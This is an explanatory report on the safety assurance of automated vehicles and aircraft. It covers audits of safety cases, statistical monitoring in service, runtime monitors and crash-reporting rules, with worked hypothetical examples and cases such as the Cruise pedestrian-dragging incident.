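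Corrie must store every version of the simulator it used for certification and be able to repeat any run exactly, including runs with random elements. The assessment should end by defining the conditions in which the simulator is reliable enough to use. Results from outside those conditions may still help Corrie's engineers but should not support a claim in the safety case.

One EU provision on the simulation team's expertise is badly worded. It says that the authority may not "substitute its judgment" with that of the manufacturer. Read literally, this stops the authority from deferring to the manufacturer, but the drafters may have meant that the authority cannot overrule the manufacturer. An auditor should confirm the meaning with the authority before relying on the provision.

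### What the UN rules and the standards add

The UN texts address much the same topics but set fewer fixed tests. Sidley's summary of the draft GTR describes periodic independent audits of the SMS, both internal and external. Authorities would judge whether the test methods and simulations are suitable, and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. R185 takes the same approach, and the guidance for both texts covers simulation credibility and confirmatory testing.

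Such rules need competent auditors. The EU requires them to know ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, and to be able to connect both to cyber security. During the UN negotiations, Switzerland asked whether a draft provision on approval authorities' competencies would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A separate UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left open what qualifications authorities and technical services should need (GlobalAutoRegs).

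UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is the closest thing to a checklist for the safety case. It lists subjects the case must address and common mistakes, and specifies which items a company may leave out and when it must give a reason. It sets no crash rate or driving test. It also calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs) and an assessor who is independent of the developers, though that person may work for the same company. For Tern's passenger doors, UL 4600 would be more useful than a fault tree because it prompts the company to consider people as well as parts.

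ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the process from design to monitoring after launch. Chen and colleagues explain that it extends ISO 26262 to vehicles with no driver to fall back on, and treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety records and validation. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation*, appeared on 31 May 2025. It is guidance, and it exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published (BSI). These probably include most of the robotaxis now on the road, although an authority can still ask their makers to explain any differences from the standard.

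Aviation also has a better timetable for audits. Under DO-178C, authorities typically review software at four stages: the plans, development when it is about half done, testing when it is about half done, and the finished product. If Fulmar's plan omits a kind of test, the authority can catch the mistake before anyone writes the code. If an auditor first sees Corrie's case a month before launch and finds a serious weakness, they have to accept it or cause an expensive delay.

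### Who audits and who pays

| Auditor | Who usually pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government authority | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | Can refuse approval | May lack specialists |
| Technical service working for an authority | Manufacturer | Has specialists and test equipment | May depend on manufacturers for repeat business |
| Third party hired by the company | Company | Can start early and see internal work | The company sets the scope and may keep the report private |
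| Company staff acting for the FAA | Company | Know the design well | Depend on the company for pay and promotion |

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer to run a unit of its own employees who approve some designs and tests on the agency's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and can keep any decision for itself. Without this system, the FAA would need far more engineers, and they might still know less about a particular aircraft than the people who built it.

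Managers may put pressure on the unit. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the rules in 2020, in part by banning interference with unit members' work. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs. An auditor examining such a unit should therefore ask who sets its members' pay, and look for a case where a member said no and the decision stood.

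#### Published audits of driverless operators

Companies more often announce that they passed an audit than publish the full report. In 2021 Motional, a robotaxi company, said that the German testing firm TÜV SÜD had reviewed its safety before it began driverless tests in Las Vegas. The review covered readiness for testing, so it is not evidence that later software or passenger service is safe. Anyone relying on such an announcement should ask for the software version, the operational design domain (ODD), the standard used and the findings that remained open.

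Cruise published a much fuller outside review in January 2024, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators and criticised its leadership and its adversarial attitude towards them. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes and found that the car had mistaken the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over. The review was frank and detailed, but it covered a single crash and its aftermath, not the whole safety case.

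### The Cybercab query

On 3 September 2026, NHTSA opened an "audit query" into Tesla's self-certification of its Cybercab, the same day Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the car in Austin. The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that it met every applicable federal standard. The agency wants to know how far that certification depended on Tesla's own decisions that certain standards did not apply.

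A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which it had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the brake standard at issue: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." NHTSA also asked about mirrors, about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing such controls afterwards could break the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

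Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla replied, but its public filing was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential (Rivers), so outsiders cannot check the answers NHTSA received. No outcome had been reported by 6 November.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, instead petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. NHTSA is also rewriting standards on brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment, but the existing ones remain in force until it finishes (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*).

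Tesla may have a reasonable argument that a foot brake serves no purpose in a car that nobody drives. But the company made that judgement itself, and the government began checking it only once the service had started. The query is also mainly about equipment, so even if Tesla wins on every point, that will not show that the Cybercab drives safely.

### Whether audits reward paperwork

A safety case can be thorough on paper and still fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of its hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and an independent adviser had endorsed the work without checking it properly. *Defeater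 Cards* (2026), a NASA-funded paper on managing doubts in safety cases, cites the review.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls building a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning", because the developer sets out to show that the system is safe. Chen and colleagues add that engineers sometimes write the formal argument afterwards, to document decisions they have already made. An auditor who checks only whether every part of the case has a document attached will favour the company that writes the best documents.

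The usual response is to require companies to look for defeaters and record them. This helps, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that the search takes a lot of work and relies on analysts who may share a bias. Corrie recorded its doubt about pedestrians who turn back, but nobody checked its view that such pedestrians were rare.

Independent reviewers are more likely to challenge that kind of decision, provided they form their own view first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests that reviewers judge the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of the case before they read the developer's assessment. The paper is about an AI model, but its advice applies equally well to vehicles. This takes almost no extra effort and makes it harder for the developer's confidence to influence the reviewer.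 It does not help if the reviewer lacks the time or skill to find the weakness, or hopes for more work from the company.

Checks in service are the strongest reply because they can show that both the company and the auditor are wrong. Suppose the auditor had made Corrie replace "rarely" with a number, such as one pedestrian in 100. Tern's cars meet about 250 people behind buses every three months, so two or three should turn back. If ten did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Corrie would have known that its assumption was wrong five months before it rewrote the pedestrian software, and before anyone was hurt.

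## Monitoring safety in service

To learn how often pedestrians turn back, Tern needs cars that detect and log the movement, a count of everyone who steps out from behind a bus, and a person to compare the number who turn back with that total. This takes little work if Corrie plans it before launch. After launch it may be impossible, because the cars will have overwritten the data.

Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described in-use safety assessment for vehicles as "conceptual, not yet operational". It presented CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that is building a monitoring and reporting system because periodic vehicle inspections do not suit technology as complex as automated driving systems.

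### Tying each indicator to a claim

Corrie takes a claim from its safety case, asks what would happen on the street if the claim were false, and looks for the most common trace this would leave.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car gives cyclists enough room | Passes within one metre at over 20 mph | Cyclists overtaken | Fleet logs |
| Pedestrians behind buses rarely turn back | People who turn back | People who step out from behind buses | Fleet logs and a sample of video |
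| The car detects snow and stops | Trips that continued in snow | Hours of snow in the service area | Weather records compared with logs |
| Remote staff answer a stopped car within 30 seconds | Slower answers | Requests for help | Tern's remote-support system |

The second row tests an assumption about people, so a high count would undermine that assumption even if Tern's cars handled every pedestrian who turned back. The last row covers Tern's staff, whom a company monitoring its cars can easily forget. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, set out a framework for deriving such measures for the safety drivers and remote operators of heavy vehicles.

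In aviation, ICAO's *Safety Performance Management Methodologies Series Runway Excursion* moves from a safety objective to an SPI and then to a target. Skua's objective might be fewer landings that run off the runway, its SPI the share of landings that touch down too far along the runway, and its target a 20% cut in that share. Unlike Corrie's limits, such a target measures improvement, and a company can need both.

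Each event also needs a definition strict enough for two analysts to reach the same count. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, by the British transport research company TRL, proposes five levels of collision severity, from light contact that nobody reports to police to serious injury or death. It classifies near-collisions as lagging measures, whereas the European Commission classifies near misses as leading ones, so two companies could publish "leading indicators" that have little in common. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists published standards for driving measures and data loggers that the UN guidance could cite.

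### What the car records and sends back

An automated car produces far more data than anyone can keep. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports 426 gigabytes per kilometre for Waymo's cars and about 33 for a research vehicle. A Tern car covers about 220 km a day, so it would produce 94 terabytes a day at Waymo's rate or 7 at the research vehicle's. Even 7 terabytes would take 16 hours to upload over a one-gigabit link. The cars therefore log limited data throughout each trip and detailed data only for selected moments.

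As a minimum, the UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving, which records the system's behaviour. It logs time-stamped events, such as switching on, leaving the ODD and falling back to a safe stop. It also stores continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision (GlobalAutoRegs). Camera images must run from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). At 30 mph, the footage before a crash covers the last 94 metres.

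Cars also carry a conventional event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed and braking. Under the EU's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the recording leaves out the vehicle's identity, its location, the driver, and the date and time. This protects privacy, but Tern would have to match the recording with its fleet logs to learn which street the car was on. In March 2026 the UN group on recorders chose ten samples a second over two for new data, despite industry complaints about the burden (GlobalAutoRegs). At 30 mph a car moves 1.3 metres between samples at the higher rate and 6.7 metres, more than its own length, at the lower one.

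Corrie needs much more than the legal minimum. A workable plan would have each car send three kinds of data:

- **A nightly summary of every trip.** This contains the miles, weather, software version, number of cyclists and pedestrians met, and smallest gap to each.
- **Full sensor data for 30 seconds around each trigger.** Triggers include contact, hard braking, a sharp swerve, a very short time to collision and any request for remote help.
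- **A random minute in every thousand, whatever happened in it.** At Tern's mileage this gives about 670 hours of driving a year, or 13 hours a week for someone to review.

The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2022) described a similar arrangement in which software signals a near miss as soon as a safety metric crosses a threshold, and the car may use that signal in deciding whether to stop. The agency left the choice of metrics and thresholds to later standards.

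#### Sources outside the car

Fleet logs contain only what the car detected, so a cyclist's complaint about a frightening pass may reveal one that the car measured wrongly. Remote-assistance requests show where the system has low confidence, and a cluster at one junction often means that the road has changed. Police reports are slow and incomplete, but they are independent of the company.

Comparing two sources also gives a rough estimate of how many contacts are missing from both. Suppose Tern's logs contain 25 minor contacts in a year and outside reports contain 20, with 16 on both lists. The logs include 16 of the 20 that outsiders reported, or 80%, so the true total is about 25/0.8 = 31. The two lists together contain 29, which leaves about two on neither list. The estimate is too low if the same contacts tend to go unrecorded in both sources, as light ones probably do.

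#### Flight data and pooled data

After each flight, an airline's software compares the recorded data with limits, such as a maximum rate of descent close to the ground, and lists every flight that exceeded one. Analysts look for patterns by airport, aircraft and procedure, and normally keep crews' names out of the results so that pilots do not fear the monitoring. International standards require such monitoring for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes. Skua's nine-seaters are much lighter, so Skua would be doing it voluntarily.

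Skua would also gain from pooling its data with other airlines. If its twelve aircraft make 24,000 landings a year, an event that happens once in 50,000 landings will occur at Skua about every two years. Fifty similar airlines would together see 24 such events a year. Robotaxi companies have no equivalent pool, and Corrie's competitors are unlikely to share their near-miss reports with it unless a regulator or an insurer organises the exchange.

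Air traffic over the North Atlantic shows why aviation monitors precursors to accidents. In 2024 aircraft flew a record 2.25 million hours there without an accident, but ICAO's *NAT Safety Briefing* estimated the risk from aircraft flying at the wrong height at 33.1 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, against a target of 5. At 2.25 million hours a year, the estimated rate means one fatal accident about every 13 years, while the target means one every 89. Even at the estimated rate, a year would have a 93% chance of passing without one. The briefing also reported that one aircraft had been at the wrong height for 170 minutes, and another for 77, before anyone detected it.

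The region responded in part by reviewing how its mathematicians calculate the risk. That may be reasonable, since a few long deviations can account for most of the estimate. But a limit has no effect if the region revises the formula whenever the result is too high, so it should publish the estimate under both the old and new methods.

### Headway, time to collision and the Commission's study

Corrie still has to choose which near misses to count. In October 2026 the European Commission gave the UN drafting group an analysis of two candidate measures, time to collision and distance headway (the gap to the vehicle in front). It used SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Headway distinguished crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did, with areas under the curve of 0.883 and 0.832 respectively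 (GlobalAutoRegs).

The analyst draws the curve by trying every possible cut-off and plotting the share of crashes caught against the share of normal driving flagged. A cut-off of two metres flags very little normal driving but misses many crashes, while one of 20 metres misses few crashes but flags a lot of normal driving. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen crash has a more dangerous reading than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

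A good score of 0.883 is not enough to make headway a useful alarm. If the readings follow normal distributions, a cut-off that catches 80% of crashes at that score also flags 20% of normal driving. Tern's fleet drives about 40 million minutes a year. Suppose 40 of those minutes contain a crash of some kind. The cut-off would flag 32 of them, along with about eight million minutes without a crash.

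The score also doesn't measure how often crashes occur. If a faulty update doubled Tern's crashes without changing the seconds before each one, headway would distinguish crashes from normal driving exactly as well as before. To predict a crash rate, Corrie would need to know how many short headways occur for each crash, and that this ratio stays the same between versions. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* says that nobody has yet established how leading indicators relate to risk, and that nobody can before deployment. It therefore recommends that companies start collecting data on both as early as possible.

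The ratio may differ for machines, because the drivers in SHRP2 were human and a car that reacts in a tenth of a second can follow more closely at the same risk. The gap also falls to zero in any rear-end crash, so part of the separation is automatic if the measurement runs up to the impact. Headway is irrelevant to the risk of hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus.

Other measures also rest on assumptions, typically about what drivers can do and how their paths will develop (de Gelder, 2023). *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compared metrics on normal motorway driving and on collisions and near misses, and found no dominant consensus among them. Hard braking, which *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, may reflect a bad junction as much as faulty software. Corrie would do best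 to compute several measures and keep those that rise and fall with its own minor collisions. The Commission plans to extend its analysis to other datasets and to field data.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Suppose Tern's cars make an average of four close passes of cyclists a month, and Corrie reviews the software after any month with nine or more. If close passes happen independently at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of nine or more in a month is 2.1%. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9786¹² = 23%.

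If an update doubles the rate to eight a month, the chance of reaching nine in any given month is only 41%. Corrie would probably get no alarm in the first month, and would wait two and a half months for one on average. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but raise more false alarms. With 200 indicators at this setting, analysts would already have about four false alarms to investigate every month, and would soon start checking alarms less carefully.

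The rule's weakness is that it ignores earlier months. Eight close passes in March, seven in April and eight in May would raise no alert, although 23 in three months is nearly twice the expected 12. An alert at 20 or more per quarter would catch this. It would give a false alarm in about 2% of quarters, or 8% of years, and detect a doubled rate in 82% of quarters. However, Corrie would have to wait until the end of the quarter for the result.

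A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids the wait. Each month the analyst adds the new count to a running total and subtracts six, which is halfway between the expected four and the worrying eight. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. With the alert threshold set at five, the three months above give totals of 2, 3 and 5, so the alert comes at the end of May.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubled rate |
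|---|---|---|
| Nine in a month | 4 years | 2.5 months |
| Ten in a month | 10 years | 3.5 months |
| Twenty in a quarter | 12 years | 3.7 months |
| CUSUM, alert at four | 7 years | 2.6 months |
| CUSUM, alert at five | 14 years | 3.1 months |

These times assume that the change comes at the start of a month or quarter. The last row has fewer false alarms and faster detection than the second and third. Corrie could improve on it by updating the total every day.

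#### Testing a new release

After an update, Corrie has a narrower problem, which is to decide quickly whether the new version is worse. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, suits this well. If n events have occurred where the old rate would have produced E, the evidence for a doubled rate is:

n × ln 2 − E

Corrie stops the test and investigates if the result reaches 2.94, and clears the release if it falls to −2.94. Those bounds allow about a 5% chance of each kind of error. In the two weeks after the update to the pedestrian software, Tern's cars had 15 hard-braking events where Corrie expected 8, so the result was 15 × 0.693 − 8 = 2.4. At the same pace, it would have reached 2.94 about three days later. If the rate had not changed, Corrie would typically have cleared the release in about two weeks.

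Corrie's original limit of three events per 100,000 miles looked simpler, but it did not specify a period. Over two weeks, 12 events are enough to cross it, and at the old rate that happens by chance in 11% of two-week periods. Over a quarter, the chance of a false alarm at the same limit is about one in a thousand. A limit is incomplete without a stated period, expected count and chance of a false alarm.

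#### Who looks, and by when

| Alert | First reviewer | Deadline | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | Tern's duty manager and Corrie's on-call engineer | One hour | Whether the other cars can keep driving |
| Indicator reaches its limit | Corrie's safety analyst | Two working days | Whether the cause is chance, a logging fault or a real change |
| Running total climbing but below its limit | Staff from both companies | Next weekly meeting | Whether to review video now |
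| No data from a car | Tern's fleet engineer | Before the next shift | Whether the car may go out |

The analyst should check the exposure and the logging first, because a change in either is common and quick to rule out. The analyst should then compare the data by software version and street before reviewing the video. If the deadline passes without an answer, the alert should go automatically to the executive responsible for safety, who can restrict the service.

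The European Commission has proposed writing some of this into the UN rules. Its October list of amendments includes leading SPIs, measurable criteria for classifying events, separate responsibilities for operators and manufacturers, and an explicit process for moving from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Monitors inside the car

Runtime monitors are programs that check the driving system while it drives, because fleet statistics take weeks to show a problem and a car that meets something strange has a second or two to respond.

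Aslam and colleagues' design has two monitors. The Function Monitor compares the lists of objects that several AI models produce from the same scene. If one model's list differs too much from the others, a voting step excludes that model. The Anomaly Monitor looks for objects unlike anything in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program that groups laser measurements into shapes and treats rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. If that is not enough, the car makes a safe stop or calls a remote operator. Either monitor also starts a recording, so that the unusual scene can be used in the next round of training.

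Aslam and colleagues built both monitors, tested them on real vehicles, and report that they work in practice. The tests show that a car can run such checks while driving, but not that the checks prevent crashes. Voting fails if all the models learned from similar data and make the same mistake, just as Corrie's two sensors failed together through one connector. The fallback program also has gaps, because a person in a wheelchair is not shaped like a rectangle or a cylinder. The design also lets a remote operator drive the car in severe cases, which the EU's 2022 text forbids.

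Another kind of monitor predicts a crash directly. *EvoEye* (2026) labels a scene unsafe if a collision will follow within a fixed number of seconds, and warns that this horizon may not leave enough time to intervene. Under the EU's cut-in formula, a car heading for a stationary object at 50 km/h needs about 1.4 seconds' warning to stop on a dry road and 2.6 seconds if the surface halves its braking. A monitor with a two-second horizon would therefore give enough warning on the dry road but not on the slippery one.

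#### What conformal calibration guarantees

Every such monitor needs a threshold for what counts as "unfamiliar" or "unsafe". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, convert each camera image into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers, and measure the image's distance from a set of reference images. In one example, a robot must not grasp an object. The distance from images of an empty gripper rises over four frames from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the monitor raises an alert at the fourth frame, when the gripper has closed. The monitors agreed strongly with the true state of the world in robot tasks, but were not tested on roads.

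They set thresholds with conformal prediction, which needs very few assumptions. Suppose Corrie takes the highest unfamiliarity score from each of 999 ordinary trips, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 950th. The highest score from the next ordinary trip is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This is true however the scores are distributed, and it needs no theory of how the neural network works.

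Corrie has to calibrate on whole trips because a 5% false-alarm rate per image, at ten images a second, would mean an alarm every two seconds.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new trip comes from the same source as the calibration trips and could have appeared anywhere among them. This assumption fails when Tern moves into a new city, when winter comes, or when Corrie changes the camera. The true false-alarm rate could then be 30% or nearly zero, and the mathematics can't be used to predict which. Even under stable conditions, 5% is an average, so the rate might be 1% on wide avenues and 20% outside a school.

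The guarantee also covers only ordinary trips, so it does not limit how many dangerous scenes the monitor misses. To limit misses to 1% in the same way, Corrie would need at least 99 recorded examples of the danger, drawn from the same source as future ones, and it will not have that many for the worst dangers.

Treating the alarm rate as an SPI is a partial remedy. If the monitor is expected to flag 5% of trips but flags 12% in a new district, conditions have shifted and Corrie should recalibrate it before relying on it there. A rate that stays at 5% is weaker evidence that conditions have not changed, because the new district could contain more strange objects while the monitor has become worse at detecting them.

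### How monitoring fails

The most common mistake is to count events without accounting for exposure. An alert at nine close passes a month was sensible for 200 cars, which were expected to have four. If Tern adds another 200 cars, it should expect eight a month, and the alert will go off in 41% of months even if the risk hasn't changed. In winter, when half the cyclists stay at home, the risk to each remaining cyclist could double and the original fleet's count would still be four. Corrie should recalculate the expected count each month from the number of cyclists its cars overtook.

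An indicator also loses its value once someone's bonus depends on it. Suppose Corrie counts braking harder than 5 m/s² and rewards engineers for reducing it. They could cap normal braking near pedestrians at 4 m/s² instead of 6. The count would fall to zero, but the car would need about seven more metres to stop from 30 mph. Measuring the smallest gap to each pedestrian as well would expose this. Tern faces the same risk with remote support, where staff can answer every request within 30 seconds by approving manoeuvres they have barely looked at.

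Events that never trigger a recording are harder to guard against. Conventional recorders typically respond to a sudden change in speed of about 8 km/h. A two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h, and a 20-tonne truck by about 0.2 km/h. More sensitive triggers can record too many events. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the vehicle makers' and suppliers' associations, argues that a sudden-deceleration trigger fires too often for a truck to keep several months of detailed data. The associations prefer to record when a collision is detected, and also on either airbag deployment or a new independent trigger. The storage problem is real, but an airbag is very unlikely to fire when a truck hits a cyclist, so whether that collision is recorded would depend largely on how well the truck detects contact.

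The agreed minimum still does not cover near misses. The Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, but in March 2026 the UN group on recorders was still clarifying what a near miss is and what recording one would add (GlobalAutoRegs). Britain has pointed out that the new UN rules also omit a record of when someone disables the system remotely (GlobalAutoRegs). Investigators would most want to know what a car could detect when one of its sensors was not working, but the EU's rules for conventional recorders do not require the car to store data from that sensor (EUR-Lex).

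Corrie can measure these gaps by staging events. Each month its engineers could roll a dummy into a parked car, brake hard beside a mock cyclist and unplug a camera, without telling the analysts. If 18 of 20 staged events reach the analysts, the real counts are probably about 10% too low. If none of the camera failures reach them, Tern needs to fix the reporting fault before relying on any of the other numbers.

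## Reporting incidents to regulators

Corrie and Tern share what they learn from their own monitoring outside the company only when a rule requires it. Suppose on Friday 5 March 2027 one of Tern's cars overtakes a cyclist too closely and clips her handlebar. An ambulance takes her to hospital with a broken collarbone. Who must report the crash, and how soon, depends on where it happened.

### The American order

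In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires crash reports only from the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, currently 106. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a crash counts if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. Without that window, companies would not have to report a crash if the system handed control to a driver one second before impact.

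The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises, but its triggers for those cars are narrower:

| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report | Report | Five days after notice |
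| Vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five days after notice |
| Lesser crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report | No report | 15th of the following month |

If Tern hears of the crash that evening, it must get a report to NHTSA by Wednesday 10 March. The form covers the vehicle, the software version, the road surface, the injuries and any police investigation, and includes a written account. Tern does not have to ask the hospital whether the injury has worsened, but if it learns on 20 March that the injury is worse than it first reported, it must file an update by 15 April.

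If the order names both companies, one report is normally enough, unless the other company has materially different information. For example, Tern might report what its remote staff saw, while Corrie's logs show that the car measured a gap of 1.2 metres that wasn't there. Corrie would then have to file as well. Each company remains responsible for making sure that a report is filed, so they should settle who will file it before launch.

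#### What the 2025 amendment dropped

These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before that, companies had one day to report a death, an injury treated in hospital or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. They also had to file a report every month, even if they had no crashes to report. The amendment ended the ten-day updates and the empty monthly reports. It also removed most duplicate reports, as well as reports of Level 2 tow-away crashes and of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car and did little damage.

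NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives two main reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. First, the deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, though NHTSA often did not begin its follow-up until several days later. Second, most companies contact the agency directly after a noteworthy crash. The staffing argument is reasonable, but the second relies on companies giving a full account when they make contact, which Cruise did not do in 2023.

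The time savings are modest. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year at roughly two hours each, and estimates a total of 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. This reduces the work across the whole industry from the equivalent of about sixteen full-time employees to about ten.

The amendment also makes it impossible to directly compare crash totals reported before and after it. Suppose Tern has 30 crashes a year, and in nine of them another driver bumps a stationary Tern car and does $500 of damage. Under the new rules, Tern's reported total falls to 21, a 30% drop with no change in safety.

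#### The 2026 extension

A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this, and companies have a legal defence against penalties if that approval lapses. In March 2026, NHTSA therefore asked for comments on extending the programme for three years. It received 14, most of them supportive.

Consumer Reports (2026) backed the extension but objected to the confidentiality rules and to the definition of "notice". The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, which can be long after it happens. Federal investigators found that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another only when the investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit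 crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify and report incidents.

That would be a better rule, because the present one gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Robotaxi operators watch their cars closely, but even they could learn of an injury late. If the cyclist rode home and went to hospital the next day, Tern might first hear of her injury in a lawyer's letter three weeks later, and its five days to report would start then.

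NHTSA left the order unchanged. It said most of the suggested changes went beyond what it intended for the extension, and it published its replies in May before sending the request to the budget office.

### California

California's DMV has long required companies that test automated cars to report, within ten days, any collision that causes injury, death or damage, however minor. Tern's report would be due by 15 March. The DMV posts these reports online, including the company's account of what happened. Its 2025 proposal to rewrite the rules would also require reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, so Tern should check the current requirements for its type of permit.

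The CPUC separately collects trip data, including mileage, from companies that carry passengers. Researchers can use this data to calculate some crash rates for California that they could not calculate from the federal data alone.

### What Cruise left out

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the next lane, and drove off. A driverless Cruise car in that lane braked but hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped on top of her. Firefighters freed her, and she survived with serious injuries.

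By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, according to the Quinn Emanuel review. Cruise said publicly that the car had "braked aggressively" but did not mention the dragging. The video it showed journalists ended at the first impact.

Cruise staff also spoke to regulators that day. They planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, and did not describe the dragging aloud. The review found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise and the DMV disagree about whether the DMV saw the whole recording, but the DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and did not give the CPUC a full account for more than two weeks.

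On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. It said the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

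The penalties came in 2024:

| Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report, which Cruise admitted filing to influence an investigation |

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The fines of about $2.1 million were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise, and losing the permits did far more damage.

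A human driver had started the crash, and Cruise might have survived if it had reported it promptly and completely. Its conduct also gives reason to doubt NHTSA's confidence in informal contact. Cruise spoke to the agency within a day and filed under the strict one-day deadline, but the agency still received a false report. Requiring companies to hand over the original recording would be a better safeguard. The recording should continue until the car has stopped for good, because the UN minimum of seven seconds after a collision could end before a stopped car moves again.

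### Europe's three kinds of report

In the EU, Corrie has to report the cyclist's injury because it is the manufacturer, and Tern does not. The European Commission calls a collision with the automated system engaged a "critical occurrence" if someone needed medical assistance, an airbag deployed, or the damage exceeded "a certain threshold", for which it gives no figure. The manufacturer must notify approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission "without delay". The rules set no deadline in hours, so Corrie's agreement with Tern should specify how quickly Tern has to call Corrie.

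The definition has no 30-second window to cover crashes just after the automated system switches off. This gap is limited because, under the 2022 text, cars that a person can also drive may switch modes only at a standstill. But the definition would still exclude a crash in which a car stopped in a traffic lane, switched itself off and was hit by a truck ten seconds later.

Corrie must also report some problems within a month if it needs to remedy them, and the full list every year:

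| Occurrence | Within a month | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Critical occurrence | Yes | Yes |
| Driving outside the ODD | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to reach a safe stop when necessary | Yes | Yes |
| New type of scenario | Only if Corrie modified the system to remove an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| Communication or cyber security problem | No | Yes |
| Failure that led the car to ask an operator to intervene | No | Yes |
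| User error or misuse | No | Yes |
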